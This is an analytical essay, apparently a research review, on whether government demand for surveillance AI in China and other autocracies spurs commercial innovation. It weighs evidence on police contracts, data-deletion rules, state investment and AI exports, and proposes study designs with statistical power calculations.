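Language models may be more useful for surveillance than surveillance is for developing language models. The China Media Project, a research group that studies Chinese media and official language, has examined patents for systems that feed surveillance data into AI. In one patent, the Fujian Police Academy proposes combining cameras, sound sensors and official reports to warn the police that a crowd may turn into a protest. If the system misses an incident, it reviews the recordings to improve its later warnings.

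Other proposals rely on "grid workers", who are usually paid to monitor a neighbourhood and report what they see through an app. A state laboratory in Henan wants to use language models to automate this kind of monitoring, with migrant workers and people on parole among the targets. A university in Chongqing has designed a system that would classify people who bring complaints to the government as high risk if, for example, they had not had steady work for over a year or had stayed indoors for a week.

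A patent shows that somebody designed a system, and the China Media Project leaves open how many of these systems the police will use. If they work, they could give the state control that it can't get from using facial recognition to identify people in a crowd. A language model could go through thousands of neighbourhood reports that no official has time to read and pick out the people who are getting angry.

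The benefit to innovation is less clear, because these systems mostly build on models already developed for other customers. The patents refer to DeepSeek, Baidu's Ernie and iFlytek's Spark. Guizhou Normal University suggested using OpenAI's GPT models, and a company in Shenzhen suggested Meta's Llama. If a police department downloads an open-weight model and runs it on its own computers, the developer may receive neither money nor data.

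The company that adapts the model for the police could still learn to sort complaints more accurately, and might then sell similar software to a bank. But this benefit would be much smaller than that of a better general-purpose model, and the company could get it just as well by helping a city sort complaints about potholes.

### China's position in facial recognition

Even in facial recognition, Chinese firms no longer have such a clear lead. *AI-tocracy* cited a ranking by the US government's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) that put Chinese firms in the top four places. NIST now tests two tasks separately. In one-to-one tests, the software decides whether two pictures show the same person, as at a passport gate. In one-to-many tests, it searches a database for a face, which is closer to what the police do.

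In August 2026 the French company IDEMIA Public Security (2026) announced top results in the one-to-many tests. *New NIST FRTE 1:N results illustrate facial recognition accuracy’s multidimensionality* (Singal, 2026) reports that a month later a little-known American developer, TrueSight Laboratories, had climbed towards the top. *NIST FRTE 1:1 update shows shifting leaders, persistent demographic disparities* (Singal, 2026) reports that the one-to-one tests have no single leader either. The trade publication Biometric Update lists the Chinese company CloudWalk among the most accurate developers in those tests, alongside Paravision from the United States, Innovatrics from Slovakia and QazSmartVision from Kazakhstan.

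The differences in accuracy between face recognition algorithms have also become smaller, and companies increasingly compete on how well their software handles large databases or faces seen from the side (Singal (2026), in *NIST 1:N results show face recognition accuracy race is tightening*). Iris ID, a newcomer, ranked 112th among more than 350 algorithms in a test on border photographs, but it missed only about 1 percent of genuine matches at a setting that would wrongly match one pair in a million.

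Companies choose whether to enter these tests, so some strong Chinese systems may be missing. But the results show that firms elsewhere can reach the same level without a Chinese police force as a customer. If the best systems are now nearly equal, more police footage may improve a firm's accuracy by less than it once did.

### Whether firms could reuse police data in the first place

Cheng and Lim question the original mechanism and its relevance today. They argue that accounts in which autocracy and AI innovation reinforce each other overstate how controlling the Chinese state is and how freely it shares its data. Their evidence comes from company documents, regulations, procurement contracts and a few interviews.

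Between 2017 and 2019 the Chinese government named 15 companies as "AI National Champions" and gave each a field to lead. State ownership of these companies averages 6.17 percent. The average is 16.3 percent across the four that specialise in vision and 2.5 percent across the other 11. Among the four, the state owns 41.6 percent of Hikvision and 23.72 percent of Yitu, which both make surveillance technology, and has no stake in SenseTime or Megvii. Four companies are too few to establish a rule, but state ownership may be higher in surveillance than in AI generally.

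Cheng and Lim acknowledge that the state can influence a company even when it owns little of it. A state body may hold a "golden share", often only 1 percent of the company, that lets it veto important decisions. Founders may also sit in national political bodies, which gives the state influence over their companies and their companies influence over the state. Robin Li, who runs Baidu, used such a position to propose rules that would help driverless cars, a business in which Baidu had invested heavily.

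#### What the contracts allow

The more serious challenge is that some contracts bar firms from keeping government data. Cheng and Lim examine a contract under which Yitu supplied facial recognition to railway police in Nanjing. Yitu had to hand over everything it developed specifically for the project, including the source code, and keep no copies. It also had to return the police data and delete them from its systems. A 2024 contract for Huawei to run cloud services for the Sichuan provincial government has similar terms, with a penalty of 30 percent of the contract's value if Huawei fails to return and destroy the data.

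If most police contracts had terms like Yitu's and firms obeyed them, a firm could not legally reuse the footage or the custom software. That would undermine the explanation in *Data-intensive Innovation and the State*, though not the observed increase in commercial products. Cheng and Lim suggest that firms innovate because the government pays them to solve difficult problems. One district of Shanghai, for example, asked for a system that could process 96 video streams at once and search a million faces with at least 99 percent accuracy. A company that built such a system would have learned something useful even if it deleted every picture afterwards.

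There are several reasons for caution:

- **The contracts.** The main Chinese studies cover 28,023 security contracts, and Cheng and Lim describe two in detail. Only Yitu's is for facial recognition, since Huawei's is for general cloud services.
- **Compliance.** A ban on keeping data doesn't show that firms obeyed it. The chip engineer who told Cheng and Lim that companies prefer not to risk breaking the law would have had little reason to say anything else. They accept that informal or secret sharing is possible.
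- **The alternative explanation.** Custom work for the police explains new government software more easily than new commercial software. It also has to explain why contracts from places with more cameras led to more commercial products than other police contracts did.

Cheng and Lim also describe the result they are trying to explain as a rise in patents, but Beraja and colleagues count registered software. One of Cheng and Lim's examples of an alternative source of data is a SenseTime patent for producing artificial pictures of faces, but it was filed in 2009, about five years before SenseTime existed. SenseTime presumably acquired the patent later, so it is weak evidence of how the company trained its software.

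Their contract evidence still matters because the economists who credit police data with helping firms never observed which data a firm kept. The founder who called the government the biggest source of data in 2019 may have been describing access that later contracts and laws restricted. China passed its Data Security Law and Personal Information Protection Law in 2021, after the period covered by the main data. So police data may have helped firms in the 2010s and become harder to reuse since then.

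If contracts with demanding requirements matter more than data, autocracy is less important, because a democratic government could also ask for 99 percent accuracy and pay for it. Cheng and Lim suggest that state support and investment drive innovation more directly than regime type does, though they say this claim may need more evidence.

### State investment as another route

The Chinese government also supports AI by buying shares in young companies through state venture capital funds. Beraja, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *Government as Venture Capitalists in AI*, traced investments by 1,863 such funds, often through several layers of other funds, to the companies that received the money. Between 2000 and 2023 the funds put 184 billion dollars into 9,623 AI firms. This is an average of nearly 8 billion dollars a year, more than the 5.6 billion the government spends each year on buying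 AI of every kind.

State funds are more common than private ones in poorer provinces, where a promising company may struggle to find an investor. They also choose firms with less of a track record. At the time of investment, privately backed firms had made about three times as much software as state-backed firms. By the end of 2023, the state-backed firms' output had grown by around 500 percent, faster than that of the privately backed firms.

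That growth rate is less impressive than it sounds because the state-backed firms started from a low level. Suppose a state-backed firm goes from 2 products to 12, a rise of 500 percent, and a privately backed firm goes from 6 to 30, a rise of 400 percent. The privately backed firm has grown more slowly but added 24 products, compared with the state-backed firm's 10. In the real data, too, the privately backed firms had produced more software in total by the end.

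The order of investments suggests that state money often attracts private money rather than crowding it out. Of the AI firms that received both, about 71 percent got state money first. Private investors were more likely to follow when a state fund had chosen the firm directly than when the money had arrived through another fund. Beraja and colleagues think that private investors treat the choice as useful information, perhaps about which firms will fit future policy. Investors might also follow because a firm with government connections is safer, whether or not its software is good.

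These comparisons are between firms that investors chose, so they don't establish what the money caused. The study also defines AI very broadly, counting 1.4 million Chinese AI firms by searching business descriptions for terms such as "automation" and "big data". The economists say more evidence is needed on whether the returns justify the spending, and they warn about corruption. A commentary in The Wire China mentions the waste and corruption in earlier state-backed funds for computer chips, though it argues that China has since changed its approach.

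China can promote AI through state investment, which need not involve repression. This investment also makes the effect of police contracts harder to measure. If a firm receives money from a state fund at about the time it wins its first police contract, researchers using an event study could wrongly attribute growth funded by the investment to the contract.

### Countries that import surveillance AI

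Most autocracies don't have a facial-recognition industry like China's, so they buy from abroad. In *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI*, Beraja and colleagues used news reports and company announcements to identify 1,636 facial-recognition deals made between 2008 and 2021. China was the seller in 250 of them and the United States in 215. China sold to 83 of the 100 largest economies and the United States to 57.

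The economists compare sales of surveillance AI with trade in other advanced technologies, such as robots, to separate any special strength China has in surveillance from its general strength in exporting. By this comparison, China is 47 percentage points more likely to sell surveillance AI to a given country than they would otherwise expect. The size of the gap is uncertain because the data on AI deals come largely from publicity, while the data on other technologies come from official trade statistics.

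Relative to its other advanced exports, China is also 22 percentage points more likely to sell surveillance AI to an autocracy or weak democracy than to a mature democracy. American sales show no such bias. But across all sellers, the average mature democracy in the sample had more import deals (18.2) than the average autocracy or weak democracy (8.5).

Unrest seems to affect when these governments buy. In a year when unrest is one standard deviation higher, an autocracy or weak democracy is about 7 percentage points more likely to import surveillance AI from China. The standard error is 4.1 points, so the estimate is not quite significant at the usual level. When the economists allow for separate trends in each country, the estimate rises to between 9 and 10 points and is just significant. They find no similar rise in purchases from the United States or in purchases by mature democracies.

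#### Control without an industry

It is less clear that the importers gain control. Among autocracies and weak democracies that imported a lot of Chinese AI during periods of high unrest, 1 of 21 later became a consolidated democracy, compared with 5 of the 23 that imported little. This gap could be due to chance. If imports made no difference, a gap at least as unlikely would appear about 19 percent of the time (by Fisher's exact test, a standard method for small samples). The gap could also arise because governments determined to stay in power buy cameras along with other things that keep them there. Beraja and colleagues find that Chinese arms imports follow a similar pattern.

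Beraja and colleagues find that elections also became less free and fair in countries that imported more Chinese AI during unrest. But the estimate for imports from the United States is similar, though less precise. They suggest that the imports and the decline may both result from a government's wider effort to tighten control, and do not claim that the software caused the decline.

Some people doubt that foreign buyers can use the technology well, because China's system also depends on its police and informers. But a government can frighten its critics without matching China, and Weber argues in *Data-Centric Authoritarianism* that many autocracies have large security forces of their own. Iran's Basij militia alone had about a million members in 2022. Chinese companies also train the buyers. In Zambia, Huawei's engineers helped officials get into opposition politicians' phones.

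Importing surveillance technology may give a government more control, but most of the innovation probably happens abroad. If a government pays $22.5 million for a Chinese system, the median price among the few Chinese deals with a known value, engineers in China write the software, and the company can use the money and experience to improve its next product. The importing country may get some installation and maintenance jobs. Beraja and colleagues find that countries without domestic investment in AI tend to import more from China, so there may be no local firm able to learn from the data.

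An importer can also pay in other ways. Weber describes free trials, subsidised prices and Chinese state loans that help poor governments buy, and a deal in which Ecuador exchanged oil for surveillance equipment. Governments must repay the loans from later budgets, and Ecuador could have used the oil to pay for something else. For most autocracies, then, the third link in the chain, from purchases to new products in local firms, is probably missing. Foreign demand could strengthen China's surveillance industry without making the countries that buy from it more innovative.

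### Russia and the Soviet Union

Russia is the most obvious candidate for a second case. Beraja and colleagues note in *AI-tocracy* that it already uses facial recognition for political control, and they say it is among the leading producers of the technology. Their evidence for the second point is thin, since Russian firms held only one of the top ten places in the older NIST ranking.

The order of events at Russia's best-known developer, NtechLab, also doesn't fit the theory. The company became famous in 2016 for FindFace, an app that let people photograph a stranger and look for a matching profile on the social network VKontakte. It later supplied technology for Moscow's surveillance cameras. NtechLab had already developed the tool with pictures from social media, so at least its first breakthrough did not depend on police footage.

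Police contracts may have paid for later improvements, but repression and war have made Russia a harder place to build a technology company. In December 2022 the country's digital minister said that about 100,000 IT specialists, roughly a tenth of the total, had left that year. Surveillance in Russia may therefore help the state keep control without adding much to growth.

#### Soviet research and secrecy

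*AI-tocracy* offers Soviet aerospace as a historical parallel. The comparison partly fits, because the government gained power and prestige from rockets and gave the engineers money and institutions. But rockets didn't help the government identify protesters, and Soviet design bureaus were state bodies with few ways to turn military work into products for ordinary customers.

Secrecy made it even harder for knowledge to spread. Mark Harrison argues in *Secret Leviathan* (2023) that secrecy protected Soviet rulers but made their state less capable. Officials spent time recording and guarding secret papers, and people often couldn't get information they needed for their work. These problems came from the same political control that was supposed to support the innovation.

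The Soviet government concentrated research, much of it military, in Russian "science cities". *The Long-Run Effects of R&D Place-Based Policies* (2022), by Helena Schweiger, Alexander Stepanov and Paolo Zacchia, compares these cities with similar Russian towns. Decades later, despite huge cuts in state funding, the science cities had more highly skilled workers and produced more international patents. Because the government chose many of the locations for military reasons, the difference is less likely to come from picking places that would have prospered anyway.

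This is good evidence that a secretive, security-driven programme can have lasting local benefits. As with the American wartime clusters, it is weaker evidence for national growth, because the scientists might also have been useful elsewhere. The researchers measured the benefits after the collapse of the Soviet Union, which the cities had not prevented.

### Imperial Germany

Germany's chemical industry, which *AI-tocracy* mentions alongside Soviet aerospace, is a poor match for the surveillance theory because it served commercial customers before the military benefited from its knowledge. Companies such as BASF and Bayer grew by selling synthetic dyes to textile makers around the world. In 1913 BASF opened the first large factory to make ammonia from nitrogen in the air, mainly for fertiliser. During the First World War, Germany used the same process to make explosives.

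The state did help, for example by funding universities and introducing a national patent law in 1877, but neither required the government to watch its citizens. Imperial Germany also had an elected parliament and fairly reliable courts, so inventors had less to fear from the ruler than in a harsher autocracy. Acemoglu and Robinson argue that Prussia's landowners accepted industry once an alliance with industrialists protected their position. This fits the history better than the surveillance theory because it explains why the regime allowed innovation without assuming that the regime's own demand caused it.

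### Israel

Israel helps separate the effect of security spending from the effect of autocracy. Beraja and colleagues mention its military-supported technology sector as an example of state-sponsored innovation in a democracy. Many young Israelis learn advanced computing during compulsory service in intelligence units, such as Unit 8200, and some later start companies. Gil Shwed served in military intelligence before he co-founded the security company Check Point.

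In Israel, the main benefit is training, which spreads more easily than police footage. A former soldier can take her skills to a hospital or a bank, while a contracted firm may have to delete a video when a project ends. But the country loses the civilian work she would have done during her service, and some recruits were talented enough to have founded companies anyway. So we can't tell from the success of Israeli firms how much the military added.

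Israel is also an imperfect example of democratic security spending. Its citizens can vote out their government, but Palestinians in the occupied West Bank live under Israeli military rule and can't vote in Israeli elections. Some of the government's demand for surveillance is therefore for monitoring people who can't vote it out.

Other research also suggests that dividing countries into democracies and autocracies is too crude. In *From Democracies to Autocracies*, Sania, Ziosi and Barez (2026) compare six AI systems, including a platform used by Chinese police, Sfera in Russia, and Lavender, which the Israeli military has used to identify suspected militants. They found features that enable authoritarian practices, such as weak human oversight and the police use of administrative data, in both democracies and autocracies, although they had expected these features to differ a great deal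 between types of government. The six systems are not a random sample, and the study doesn't measure innovation, but it does show that surveillance AI isn't confined to autocracies.

If an autocracy has a particular advantage, it must be that it can collect data that citizens of a democracy could refuse to give. This may have helped facial recognition firms in China, which needed many pictures of the same people. It matters much less for a language model trained on the public web, or for a company whose founders learned their skills in the army.

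## Designing the studies that are still missing

A study is easier to judge if the researcher decides in advance which results would count against the claim. The table lists such results for each of the five links from a threat against the regime to further purchases.

| Link | Evidence needed | Result that would support it | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A threat leads officials to buy surveillance AI | Dated purchases, and a count of unrest that local officials can't influence | Police purchases rise after unrest by more than hospital purchases do | Purchases follow budgets, crime or falling prices, whatever the level of unrest |
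| The purchases give the regime more control | Protests, arrests and changes of leader before and after adoption | Protests fall without rising nearby, in places that did not also add informers or censors | Protests move elsewhere, or fall only in censored sources |
| The purchases lead contracted firms to new products | Output and sales of firms that won contracts and firms that bid and lost | Winners sell more new commercial products than losing bidders | The gap disappears between firms that received equal sums, or nobody buys the products |
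| The wider economy gains more than the purchases cost | Productivity, staff and research among customers, rivals and other industries | The economy gains more per yuan than from equal spending on something else | Other industries lose as much as the suppliers gain, or another use of the money does as well |
| Growth and control lead the ruler to keep buying and to let firms innovate | Purchases in calm years, and how the state treats the suppliers' owners | Purchases continue as unrest falls, and suppliers face fewer seizures than other firms | Purchases dry up in calm years, or the ruler seizes successful suppliers |

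The published evidence is thinnest for the last two links, so the four designs below all look beyond the contracted firms.

Researchers could also cheaply improve the evidence on the contracted firms by comparing winners of police contracts with firms that narrowly lost. *AI-tocracy*, by Beraja and colleagues, mentions that the Chinese procurement database lists the losing bids for some contracts. A narrow loser wanted the work and thought it could do it, so it is a better guide than a firm that never bid to what the winner would have done without the contract. The comparison fails if officials rig close contests for their favourites. Researchers should also keep losing bidders in the study if they win a contract later, because dropping them would leave only the firms that never win, which are probably weaker.

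### Comparing surveillance with equal spending on something else

Suppose a government spends 100 million yuan on police facial recognition and the suppliers develop 6 more commercial products as a result. Whether that is a good return depends on what else the government could have done with the money. The alternatives below use invented numbers.

| Alternative use of the money | Commercial products it leads to | Advantage of the police contracts |
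|---|---|---|
| No spending | 0 | +6 |
| AI for hospitals | 5 | +1 |
| Open research grants | 8 | −2 |

Comparing police contracts with no spending would attribute the whole gain of 6 to surveillance, although most of it comes from having a large customer of any kind. The comparison would also have to subtract the harm done by raising 100 million yuan in taxes. If the government spends the same amount either way, the taxes cancel out and only the difference between the two uses remains. The claim depends on that difference, since few people doubt that a big order helps the firm that gets it.

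Hospitals are a natural alternative because they too hold data that private firms can't easily collect. In *Data-intensive Innovation and the State*, Beraja and colleagues cite a medical AI contract between Britain's National Health Service and Amazon. They say Amazon needs unpublished patient data for this work and could use what it develops in its commercial products.

With research grants or public data, the government can also let everyone use the results. Beraja and colleagues warn that giving data to selected firms may discourage new competitors. They cite a 2021 study by Nagaraj in which public satellite maps led to more gold discoveries and encouraged new firms to enter. An equal-spending study should therefore count the firms that start up after each kind of spending, as well as measure the output of the firms that got the money.

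A researcher could use the Chinese data to pair each police contract with one of similar value that a hospital, school or public bank awarded in the same year to a firm of similar size. AI firms won 6,557 contracts from such bodies, compared with 28,023 from security agencies. Matching on value and size separately would avoid the problem of the combined index in *AI-tocracy*. The researcher should report what the public gets from each purchase, such as fewer burglaries or earlier diagnoses, separately from the effect on innovation.

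### Design 1: following patents and engineers into other industries

If work for the police produces knowledge that other industries can use, researchers should be able to trace some of it. Inventors cite the earlier patents they build on, and engineers take their skills with them when they change jobs.

The data would come from Chinese patents, which list the owner, inventors, technical field and citations, and from career histories on professional networking sites. *AI Patents in the United States and China* (Fang, Gu and colleagues, 2026), which deals with knowledge flows, would be a place to start.

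For this comparison, a researcher would count how often inventors in unrelated fields, such as medical imaging or farm machinery, cite the patents of a firm with a police contract before and after the contract. They would do the same for patents of the same age and field that belong to a losing bidder or to a firm with an equally large hospital contract. The researcher has to decide beforehand whether to measure the change in numbers or in proportion. If citations rise from 20 to 40 a year for the firm with the police contract and from 15 to 30 for the comparison firm, the contract seems to have added 5 citations a year by the first measure and to have had no effect by the second, because both firms' citations doubled.

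Researchers need to count engineers moving both into and out of surveillance firms. If 30 engineers leave a surveillance firm for other industries over five years while the firm hires 50 from those industries, the other industries end up with 20 fewer engineers, even though the departures alone would look like a spillover. To find out whether the engineers who left learned anything useful from work on police contracts, researchers could compare companies that hired them with similar companies that hired from AI firms without police contracts.

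The main threat to the design is that citations and job moves measure contact rather than benefit. Patent examiners add some citations, so the inventor may never have read the cited patent. Engineers may leave because the surveillance firm is shrinking, so their departure is weak evidence of how useful their skills are elsewhere. The design could also miss real spillovers, because firms may keep their police work secret instead of patenting it.

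### Design 2: measuring the productivity of the suppliers' customers

A shopping centre or factory that buys better software should be able to produce more with the same staff and equipment. Measuring this productivity would test the claim more directly than counting software products, because it would show whether the products are useful.

The researcher would need to know who buys from whom. Listed Chinese companies often name their largest customers and suppliers in their annual reports. Value-added tax invoices connect far more sellers and buyers, but tax authorities rarely let outsiders use them. The buyers' accounts then give their productivity:

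productivity growth = output growth − (labour share × labour growth) − (capital share × capital growth).

If a customer's output grows by 6 percent, its labour by 3 percent and its equipment by 4 percent, and labour's share of costs is 0.6, its productivity has grown by 6 − 1.8 − 1.6 = 2.6 percent.

The comparison should use only customers that were already buying from the supplier before it won its police contract. Otherwise, a fast-growing chain of shops may pick the supplier because the supplier has just become well known, and growth that was already under way would then look like an effect of the software. The comparison group would be the existing customers of losing bidders, or of firms that won hospital contracts of similar value.

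The biggest threat here is that a company that buys the software may gain at another company's expense. If a shop uses customer tracking to draw people away from the shop next door, its measured productivity rises and its neighbour's falls. The study therefore has to include competitors of the companies that buy the software. Accounts also record revenue rather than quantities, so a company that uses the software to charge higher prices can appear more productive without producing more.

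This design lets a researcher estimate the effect on national productivity from firm-level results. A common approximation multiplies the firms' productivity gain by the ratio of their sales to national output. If the affected customers have sales worth 5 percent of national output and become 1 percent more productive, national productivity rises by about 0.05 percent. The researcher can do the same calculation for the hospital suppliers' customers and compare the results.

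### Design 3: using the staged rollout of camera programmes

China installed its street cameras in stages, so for some years researchers can compare cities that had them with cities that did not yet have them. The best-documented case is the 3111 Initiative, the street-camera phase of a police project called Golden Shield. Chen's *Does State Surveillance Benefit a Firm's Internal Control?* divides it into three waves. Beijing, Hangzhou, Jinan and Suzhou had working systems in 2008, another 22 cities had them by 2010, and another 148 by 2012.

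Chen combines these dates with 18,757 annual records of listed companies to study internal control, meaning how well companies check their own accounts and operations. Chen finds that companies' internal control scores were 2.7 percent higher once their city had cameras. A researcher could use the same dates to study patents, new companies or productivity instead.

However, the 3111 Initiative ended in 2012, and the contracts in the main studies of facial recognition begin in 2013, so its rollout is mostly a test of cameras. Sharp Eyes is a closer match for those studies. Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, describes it as an extension of the Skynet network with extra cameras, facial recognition and big data, and reports that Yizhuang, on the edge of Beijing, began using it in October 2017. A researcher would probably have to work out the dates for other places from local tenders. The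 programmes also overlap, so a city that joined one late may already have had cameras from another.

The order of the rollout was not random either. The first four cities were large and rich, and the police may have moved sooner in places where they expected trouble. Xu, who used the staged rollout of Golden Shield to study repression, dealt with this partly by giving more weight to comparison counties whose earlier trends resembled those of the counties with new systems. That helps only if past trends reflect the reasons the police chose a place.

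#### Growth that comes from safer streets

The main threat is that cameras can raise output without any new technology spreading. In *Keeping an eye on the villain*, Ma, Xu and colleagues (2026) find that crime fell faster in Chinese cities with denser camera networks. In an earlier version of the study, Feng, Ma and colleagues also link the cameras to a greater sense of security and longer working hours, especially for women. Chen finds more local employment and attributes it to people moving to safer cities. If so, other cities lost those people, and the country gained less than the cities with cameras did.

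Researchers could use geography to separate the effects of safety from those of technology, because police generally hire firms from elsewhere. Suppose police in Jinan buy from a company in Shenzhen. Any benefit from safer streets should appear in Jinan, while knowledge from the project should first help firms near the engineers in Shenzhen, or the company's customers wherever they are. If output rises only in Jinan, the cause is probably safety.

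Ma and colleagues use the presence of local camera makers before the cameras went up as an instrument. It would be a bad choice for studying innovation, because a city with camera makers already has engineers who invent things. It is reasonable for studying crime, which a camera factory does little to affect directly.

New measures could make studies less dependent on procurement records. *Limited Deterrence, Strong Preemption*, a conference paper from August 2026, uses computer vision to find cameras in 8.2 million street-view images of China and links them to 136,330 protests. More facial-recognition capacity in a city is associated with far fewer protests, but the number of cameras alone makes no reliable difference. In the most heavily watched spots, cameras reduce protest only within about 200 metres, and some protests appear to move 200 to 400 metres away. A study comparing neighbouring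 blocks could therefore count a protest that moved as one the police prevented. The paper still relies on procurement data to measure facial recognition, which street photographs can't show.

### Design 4: comparing countries that adopt at different times

A panel of countries is the only one of these designs that can measure growth and regime survival directly. The trade data collected by Beraja and colleagues are a good basis for it, covering 36 exporting and 136 importing countries, according to their article in the Taipei Times (2024). The researcher would need to add purchases from domestic firms, because trade data alone would make countries such as China appear to have adopted very little surveillance technology.

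The study would compare each country's growth, and the yearly chance that its regime falls, before and after its first large purchase of surveillance technology. Countries that bought later would serve as a comparison group for estimating what might have happened without the purchase. Producers and importers need separate estimates because most importers have no facial-recognition industry that could learn from police work, so a lack of growth among them would not refute a claim about China.

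Beraja and colleagues found that autocracies tend to buy surveillance technology after unrest, which is the main threat to the design. Unrest can reduce growth and bring down rulers, so the technology could appear to cause the problems that led the government to buy it. The bias can also go the other way if the rulers who buy are those most determined to stay in power.

The design needs something that affects surveillance purchases but is unrelated to domestic threats. American trade restrictions on certain Chinese suppliers might qualify, if they delayed sales to countries that already used those suppliers' older equipment. But those countries may also depend on China for loans and construction, and the study would have to show that these did not change at the same time.

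### Testing the role of police data with the 2021 laws

None of the four designs can show whether firms benefit from police data or from something else in the contract. Two Chinese laws might help researchers find out: the Data Security Law, which took effect on 1 September 2021, and the Personal Information Protection Law, which took effect on 1 November that year.

Under the Data Security Law, a company that stores or processes government data may not keep, use or share the data without authorisation. Under the Personal Information Protection Law, anyone who collects images with cameras in public places may use them only for public security, unless the people shown give separate consent. That law also requires contractors to return or delete personal data when their contract ends.

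The laws give the state much more freedom than companies. Government bodies don't need consent to process personal data for their legal duties, and they don't have to inform people if doing so would interfere with those duties. This difference makes the laws useful for research, because the police can keep filming and buying software while their suppliers lose the right to reuse the footage.

The test would compare data-rich and data-scarce police contracts before and after the laws:

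| What causes the extra commercial software | Expected change in the extra gain from data-rich contracts |
|---|---|
| Firms reuse the footage | It shrinks |
| Firms reuse algorithms trained on the footage | Little change |
| Places with more cameras are better customers | Little change |

A clear fall would be good evidence that firms had been reusing footage. If nothing changed, there would be at least three possible explanations: firms might ignore the law, they might reuse only the algorithms, or the data might never have mattered. To separate the effect of reusing algorithms from the effect of having a good customer, a researcher could compare contracts that give the police ownership of the code with those that let the firm keep it.

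Some firms had little to lose from the laws. For example, the railway police in Nanjing already required Yitu to delete their data, so contracts with such terms should serve as a comparison group. Firms that had won contracts years earlier could keep using what they had already built, so the effect should be clearest among firms whose first contract came after 2021.

The consent rules also apply to shops, and may have made them less willing to buy facial recognition. A fall in commercial software after 2021 would therefore prove little on its own. Comparing firms with data-rich and data-scarce contracts removes this problem if both groups relied equally on shops. The pandemic, American restrictions and the rush into generative AI all came at about the same time, and each could have affected the two groups differently.

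No study seems to have used the laws in this way yet, and the first attempt may well be inconclusive. The extra gain from data-rich contracts was 1.861 products before the laws, with a standard error of 0.55. If a sample from after the laws were equally large, the standard error of the change would be

√(0.55² + 0.55²) ≈ 0.78.

Even if the laws wiped out the whole gain, a study of that size would have only about a two-in-three chance of finding a statistically significant change.

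### How large a study has to be

Researchers usually want at least an 80 percent chance of detecting a real effect at the 5 percent significance level. For that, the true effect has to be at least about 2.8 times the standard error. An estimate must be more than 1.96 standard errors from zero to count as significant, and the true effect must be another 0.84 standard errors beyond that threshold for 80 percent of estimates to exceed it.

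In *AI-tocracy*, the comparison between police contracts and other public contracts, with controls for firm and contract size, has a standard error of 1.616 commercial products. A study with that precision reliably detects only effects above

2.8 × 1.616 ≈ 4.5 products.

The estimate was 1.979. If that is the true effect, a study like this one has only about a 23 percent chance of detecting it, so an insignificant result is weak evidence that police contracts have no special effect. A significant result would overstate the effect by at least 60 percent, because an estimate must be at least 3.2 to be significant.

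Standard errors shrink with the square root of the amount of data, so halving one takes four times as many independent observations.

| Effect to detect (products) | Standard error needed | Data needed, relative to *AI-tocracy* |
|---|---|---|
| 4.5 | 1.62 | 1 time |
| 2.3 | 0.81 | 4 times |
| 2.0 | 0.71 | 5 times |
| 1.0 | 0.36 | 20 times |

Independent observations are hard to get because firms that work for the same police department share its budget, cameras and demands. The tenth firm in a prefecture therefore adds less information than the first. Suppose a study has 5 firms in each prefecture and the correlation between their outcomes is 0.2. Quadrupling the number of firms per prefecture to 20 would reduce the standard error by only 18 percent, compared with 50 percent if the outcomes were uncorrelated. Quadrupling the number of prefectures would help more, but the Chinese data already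 cover 344, and few are left to add.

For the equal-spending comparison, researchers mostly need more data on firms that supply hospitals and schools, and those records are also less sensitive than police records. In *Data-intensive Innovation and the State*, 919 firms won their first contract from a security agency and only 174 from another public body. If outcomes vary equally in both groups, doubling the number of police suppliers would cut the standard error of the difference between the groups by about 4 percent, while doubling the number of other suppliers would cut it by 24 percent.

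### Records that disappear

Since about 2022, foreign users have lost access to some Chinese databases of companies, patents and procurement, and officials have taken down notices of sensitive purchases. Officials don't delete records at random, so the gaps can bias estimates as well as make them less precise. If police sign 10 contracts in a calm quarter and 12 after unrest, and officials later delete 10 percent of the first group and 25 percent of the second, the database will show 9 contracts for each period, and researchers will miss the increase after unrest.

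Anyone starting a study should save dated copies of every contract notice before analysing anything, because officials remove some of them. Beraja and colleagues have deposited the data for *AI-tocracy* in Harvard's Dataverse and the data for *Data-intensive Innovation and the State* in Zenodo. Xu's files for the study of Chinese counties are also in the Dataverse. Where old copies of notices survive, researchers can compare them with what is still online to see which kinds of contract officials remove. Company prospectuses and annual reports can fill some of the gaps, at least for large suppliers.

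Two separate sources on unrest are better than one because their overlap helps to estimate how many protests both have missed. If one source lists 200 protests, another lists 100, and 40 appear in both, the first includes 40 percent of the second's protests. If it includes 40 percent of all protests, the true number is 200 / 0.4 = 500. The method assumes that a protest missing from one source is no more likely to be missing from the other. If censors remove the same protests from the news and social media, the overlap will be too large and the estimate too low, so 500 would be a minimum.

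### Too few collapses, and too many successes

Regimes rarely fall, which severely limits what the panel of countries can show. Suppose it covers 70 autocracies for 14 years, or 980 country-years, and that half of these come after the country adopted surveillance AI. If 2 percent of regimes fall in a normal year and the technology cuts this to 1.5 percent, the researcher can expect about 10 collapses without it and 7 with it. Chance alone could easily produce a gap of that size. Detecting the effect reliably would take about 22 times as much data, which is more than exists.

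Researchers could measure a regime's stability by events more frequent than its fall, such as attempted coups, defections by ministers, or protests that spread to several cities. These events are less final, but there are enough of them to analyze. Researchers should choose their measures before looking at the results, because if they test a dozen, one will probably show an effect by chance.

The sample also has to include every autocracy that adopted control technology, even those that stagnated or no longer exist, as well as democracies that bought the same cameras. China, the Soviet Union and imperial Germany come up in this debate because their technology impressed people. Suppose that 20 autocracies spend heavily on control technology, and that 5 famous successes grow by 6 percent a year while the other 15 grow by 1 percent. A study of only the 5 successes would report growth of 6 percent,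 although the average across all 20 is 2.25 percent.

The same problem can affect firms. Beraja and colleagues built their list from active facial-recognition companies, so their estimates may miss the failure of a company that took on a police contract, neglected its other customers and went bankrupt before they drew up the list. Business registers usually record closures, so a new study could begin with every firm that existed in 2013 and count zero new products for each year after a firm shut down.
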